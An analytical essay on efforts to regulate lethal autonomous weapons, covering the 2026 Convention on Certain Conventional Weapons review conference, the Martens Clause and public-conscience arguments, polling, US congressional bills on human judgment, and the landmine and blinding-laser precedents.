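The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Guterres opened it with a video message asking for negotiations on binding rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). He had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of the year, when he leaves office.

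Supporters argued that the time for preliminary discussion had passed. In September the ICRC's delegate had repeatedly described the experts' mandate as finished, and Panama had proposed limiting any similar mandate to five meeting days. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate.

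About 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Those 100 countries make up about 78% of the 128 parties, not far below the 84% of UN members that had voted for the October resolution. A majority of that size was enough to pass a text in New York but not to start negotiations in Geneva.

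Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on a softer one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which quotes the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni (press reports spell the surname in several ways). CNA reports that the word was "elaborate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the experts now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, possibly as a new protocol.

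"Elaborate" doesn't exclude a treaty. The UN used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that produced its convention on cybercrime. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just list possible elements. The two-year timeline is also much closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five that the United States proposed. But the United States and the other opponents kept what mattered most to them, since the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and any party can veto that decision in 2028.

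Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from reviewing how well states obey the convention's existing rules. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

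### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. A group of willing states could write its own treaty, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could launch negotiations by majority vote. Either way, the United States, Russia and Israel would lose the veto they have in the CCW.

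Singapore stated the main objection in September. It regards a binding instrument as the gold standard, but doubts that one could be effective without the states that have significant capabilities to develop and operate the weapons. A treaty that Russia had refused to sign would not have changed the legality, for Russia, of its drone strike on the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. Others object to having two sets of rules. India warned against parallel mandates, and South Korea feared that they would undermine common norms. South Africa, like Brazil, wants a negotiating mandate, but it also cautioned against moving the talks, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests.

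The argument for leaving is that keeping the major powers in the talks requires concessions, and the September cuts show how large these are. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which a consensus text is unlikely to contain while the United States and Russia object. It would at least bind the states that joined, and they could refuse to buy or host such weapons, including those of an ally. That would raise awkward questions for NATO members that rely on American systems, so some of them would probably stay out. Supporters also hope that a treaty would make the weapons disreputable in other states, which may happen over decades but is the least certain of the benefits.

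Staying in the CCW also offers less assurance than its defenders suggest, because a state can let a protocol pass by consensus without joining it. Even a successful negotiation in Geneva might not bind the United States or Russia.

The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty among a hundred states could require each to stop its own companies from making and exporting such weapons. The components would be much harder to control, since some are ordinary commercial computers and software.

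The option of leaving the CCW may be more useful to treaty supporters than leaving it. Russia calls discussion in other forums "counterproductive", and nearly every opponent of a binding treaty praised the CCW in September as the right place for the subject. They evidently prefer a forum where they have a veto, so the majority can use the possibility of leaving as leverage before 2028. After the conference, the ICRC urged states to "find a way to deliver" on the call to negotiate made by 163 of them.

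## Whether public opposition carries legal or political weight

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that public opposition to them already matters in law, because international humanitarian law refers to "the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty fixing the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states thought it would protect their people too little. Martens's compromise kept people under the protection of general principles wherever the treaty had no rule. In the modern version, from the 1977 Additional Protocol I, those principles come from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

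### The argument from the Martens Clause

The fullest statement of the argument is Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call*, which the group published in August 2018 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It has four premises:

- No treaty deals specifically with weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so the Martens Clause applies to them.
- The clause obliges states to judge such weapons by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
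- The opinions of the public and of governments reveal that conscience.
- Both the public and governments reject the weapons.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the weapons would violate the clause and that states should ban them. It is less clear whether they are already illegal. Some lawyers' reading of the clause implies that they are, but Bonnie Docherty, the report's lead writer, told the UN expert group that month that the clause shows "a gap in international law that needs to be filled", which suggests that they are not yet prohibited.

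Human Rights Watch appeals to the principles of humanity as well as the public conscience. It argues that a machine breaches those principles because it cannot feel compassion or understand the value of the life it takes. An essay in Defense One (2015) separates this kind of objection from the complaint that AI cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Neither better software nor a change in public opinion would answer the objection that machines lack compassion and understanding.

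### What the clause can do

The best test of the argument is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits their threat or use. Campaigners, borrowing the wording of the Martens Clause, sent the court millions of signed "declarations of public conscience".

The court supported the premise that the clause applies to new weapons. In passages that Human Rights Watch quotes, it found that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch replies that the law covers them only in general terms. By that standard, existing law has a gap for almost every new weapon,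 so the premise is easy to accept and doesn't establish much.

The court gave less support to the premise about the clause's legal force. It treated the clause as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, then applied that law in the ordinary way. It found that using them would generally be illegal. By the president's casting vote, after a 7–7 split, it declined to decide whether a state could use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. By 11 votes to 3, it found no comprehensive ban in treaties or custom. That finding counts against the idea that the public conscience can outlaw a weapon by itself, because nuclear weapons were the obvious candidate.

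The opinion leaves the question open because it is advisory and the court never expressly rejected the stronger reading. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented, thought the clause had legal authority of its own. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg had also called the clause a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific rules don't cover. The table sets out three readings that Human Rights Watch describes and applies them to the drone that hunts rocket trucks for an hour with no radio link.

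| Reading | What the clause does | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A treaty's silence does not make something lawful, because custom still applies | Lawful if its use meets the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution |
| Guide to interpretation | Where a rule is in doubt, lawyers should prefer the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience | Doubtful rules would count against it |
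| Independent source of law | A weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful | Unlawful if the public conscience really rejects it |

Human Rights Watch objects that the first reading makes two of the clause's three phrases redundant, which is a fair point about drafting. Under the second reading, which comes from the jurist Antonio Cassese, a court could adopt the stricter rule where the law is in doubt. For example, lawyers disagree about whether an operator must finish verifying a target before launch, and a court that followed Cassese could decide that the operator must.

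The United States takes a narrow view of the Martens Clause. It told the UN talks in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that the clause is relevant to moral and ethical discussion of autonomy in war. Human Rights Watch's more recent wording is similar. Wareham (2025), in *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told diplomats that the clause creates a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account. That version is much easier to defend, but a state could consider the ethical concerns and still field the weapon.

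### Whose conscience counts

Even on the strongest reading, someone has to determine what the public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch looks first at polls, including a 2018 Belgian survey in which 60% wanted their country to support a ban and 23% did not. It concedes that polls alone are not enough, because answers depend on the questions and may not reflect moral thought.

In a 2015 survey of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, 56% opposed developing and using autonomous weapons. But only 34% of all respondents opposed them because "humans should always be the one to make life/death decisions". The other opponents gave reasons such as unreliability. Conscience implies a sense of moral obligation, and by that measure a large minority of respondents opposed the weapons on grounds of conscience.

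Horowitz goes further. Opposition in his experiments shifted with the context, so he thought campaigners were claiming too much about the public conscience too early. Opposition that gives way when a rival is mentioned doesn't seem to be a "dictate" of that conscience.

Carpenter replies that such scenarios don't measure people's underlying view, and an analogy to torture strengthens this reply. Many people who condemn torture approve of it in a story about a hidden bomb, but few people treat this as a reason to legalise it. The prohibition stands because states decided that it should hold even when people are frightened.

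But the analogy with torture also weakens the campaigners' case. The ban on torture doesn't depend on opinion polls, so polls can't undermine it. If lawyers should ignore public opinion when a frightening scenario weakens opposition, they need a reason to rely on it when a short question with no scenario produces stronger opposition.

Human Rights Watch gives more weight to experts because they have thought about the subject for longer. It lists more than 3,500 scientists who signed an open letter for a ban, and more than 160 faith leaders and the heads of 116 AI and robotics companies who also signed statements against the weapons. Nobody circulated a letter for those who disagreed, so the lists can't show the balance of expert opinion. The 2019 survey of AI researchers is better evidence, and it found strong opposition. Experts can also drop their commitments. Human Rights Watch counted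 Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, which Google abandoned in February 2025.

The evidence from governments is weaker, because their policies show that they mean different things by human control. By 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, and nearly every state that spoke at talks that April stressed human control. Human Rights Watch reasons that requiring human control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it, but that would follow only if governments meant the same thing by the term. The evidence even includes Russia, which warned in 2013 of "serious implications for societal foundations" but voted against negotiations in October 2026.

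The vote by 163 states for negotiations is stronger evidence than anything available in 2018. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons suggests how a court might treat it. The General Assembly had asked every year, by a large majority, for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The court took this as a sign that most states wanted a prohibition, not that one already existed. A court could draw the same inference from a vote to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, although states sometimes write down a rule that already binds them.

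Majority opposition doesn't make autonomous weapons illegal. The Martens Clause gives states a reason to consider that opposition, and perhaps a way to interpret unclear rules. In 2018 the ICRC left open whether the clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline, but observed that humanity and public conscience had driven states to negotiate treaties on particular weapons. On that view, public opinion matters mainly through its political influence on states.

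### How much the public has noticed

Politicians have little to fear from voters who have not noticed an issue. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, 8% of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. Mother Jones also reports that almost two-thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". These shares add up to well over 100%, so they can't all be right, and one of the larger figures may combine two answers. The 8% is plausible, because in the February poll for ITIF (2026) only 12% had heard "a lot" about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was then at its height.

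Jonathan Guyer, a co-author of the September survey, thinks people would be "pretty shocked" that intelligence officers use the same AI that the public uses for homework. That may be true of some people, but the Slingshot interviews suggest that others would be impressed. Opinion on a subject this unfamiliar could still shift in either direction, so it is weak evidence of a settled public conscience.

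People have noticed AI in general. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 8 in 10 adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, wanted the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half attached that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to the Associated Press story in Daily Sabah.

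This is not a mandate for human control of weapons, because the question was about AI in general. A truck driver from Minnesota who took part talked about losing his job and about robots turning on people, as in the film *Terminator*. Those worries differ from the concern that an officer might approve a list of targets too quickly. People can also call any number of aims important without having to give anything up.

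The poll suggests that neither party has a clear advantage on AI. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is real electoral pressure, but the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, and didn't mention weapons.

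### Human judgment in the defense bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the Pentagon's standard on autonomous weapons into law. The bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as essentially a ban on applying lethal force without such judgment.

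"Ban" is generous, because "appropriate" is as undefined as it is in Directive 3000.09. The more important provisions are the specific ones. According to Liang, weapons would have to:

- let operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- send controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

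A strict reading of the draft's requirements would rule out the truck-hunting drone with no radio link, which the Directive permits. The records would help investigators determine whether software or a person made a mistake. The draft would also write the Directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it on their own authority. This matters now because the Pentagon has orders to rewrite the Directive.

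Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the draft does not directly address the Directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Existing law only requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice giving the reasons and expected duration. Basumallik et al. suggest that Congress should also be told when a waiver runs longer than planned.

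Much of the Senate text comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill also directed the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the committee kept that instruction. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". This would write conditional opposition into law, but people who reject machine killing on principle would get only a delay.

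Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed a stricter rival bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would make a named commander accountable for every attack, or class of attacks, by a weapon that uses AI to recommend or engage targets, regardless of how much the AI contributed. This commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be far from the strike.

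Schiff's bill would also restore and widen the sentence about lost contact that the Pentagon removed in 2023. It would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from attacking individual targets, groups or types of target that an authorised operator had not previously selected. The wording leaves a loophole, because a drone that lost contact could keep hunting rocket trucks if choosing "rocket trucks" counts as selecting a type of target, but not if the operator must also have chosen the particular truck.

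In July, Republican Tom Barrett and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House. The Office of Representative Tom Barrett (2026) explains that American forces could use autonomous weapons to kill intentionally only with "meaningful human oversight" or with a person in the loop to make the decision. Because either would be enough, a person could oversee the weapon without making the decision to kill. The bill exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), so the Pentagon's clearest argument for flexibility doesn't apply to it.

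| Proposal | Main requirement | Drone with no radio link | Position by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft defense bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with supervision and manual control | Doubtful on a strict reading | Committee approved it 18–9; the full Senate had not debated it |
| House defense bill | Pentagon must update its policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility | Left to the Pentagon | House passed it 216–212 |
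| Schiff's bill | A named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks | Depends on what counts as selecting a target | Referred to committee |
| Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs's bill | Human oversight or a human decision for intentionally lethal strikes | Unclear | Referred to committee |

None of these had become law by 5 December. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50 to 46 in July, as it needed 60 votes in favour. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* pointed to the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare as another unsettled question.

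If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Congress starts again. That might help the Senate's language more than it hurts, because Democrats will control both chambers and Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the draft.

### Whether the sponsors cite opinion

The sponsors argued mostly on grounds other than public opinion. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), a summary of the Coons and Reed bill, opens with the threat from China and Russia. Coons and Reed's announcement presented the bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies. Beyer argued on moral grounds that no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being. Schiff came closest to invoking the public, saying in a press release reported by Gizmodo that the Pentagon's use of AI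 should match Americans' "national security and privacy priorities".

In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the draft on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an interest group, and cited the group's own poll, in which 75% wanted "meaningful human judgment" in decisions on lethal force. That figure came from the vaguer of two questions, which fits the draft's vaguer standard more closely. The same poll found that 72% wanted a human operator to approve lethal force, which the draft would not require.

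The timing of the bills also suggests that public opinion was not their main cause. Polls had shown majorities against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and Congress had responded with reporting requirements. The bills were introduced within months of the Anthropic dispute, and Liang attributes them to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy. Public opinion probably made the bills politically safe to sponsor, which is a weaker influence than making them risky to oppose.

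### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as the precedent for autonomous weapons, because states outlawed the lasers before any army had used them widely. The Martens Clause played a part in that ban. At a meeting the ICRC held in 1991, one of its lawyers urged states to take the clause into account, and other speakers called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable". An ICRC campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against the lasers by consensus. Two months later the European Parliament used language from the clause to urge states to ratify the protocol.

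In that case, public pressure came from a specialist campaign with powerful pictures, without a mass movement. The ban also required armies to give up very little. The Pentagon had announced a month before the protocol that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban covers only weapons designed for that purpose, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

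Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would affect war far more than blinding lasers, and that this makes a ban more urgent. It also makes a ban harder to get, because states defend weapons they expect to need. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers, which are recognisable by the injuries they cause. A truck looks the same after an autonomous strike as after one that an officer approved.

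Landmines are the better example of mass pressure. In 1996 the parties to the same convention tightened the rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to write their own treaty, and 122 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of more than a thousand groups, had persuaded many medium-sized powers to support a ban. It shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

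The campaign against landmines could point to thousands of people, many of them farmers and children, whom mines had killed or maimed long after the wars ended. Opponents of autonomous weapons have fewer victims to point to, partly because they are trying to act before there are many, and partly because investigators can seldom prove that a machine chose the target. The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are among the first victims they can point to.

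The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, although it made mines disreputable enough that legal trade in them nearly stopped. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, all citing the threat from Russia, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. People in the survey experiments dropped their objections for much the same reason, after reading that a rival was building the weapon too.
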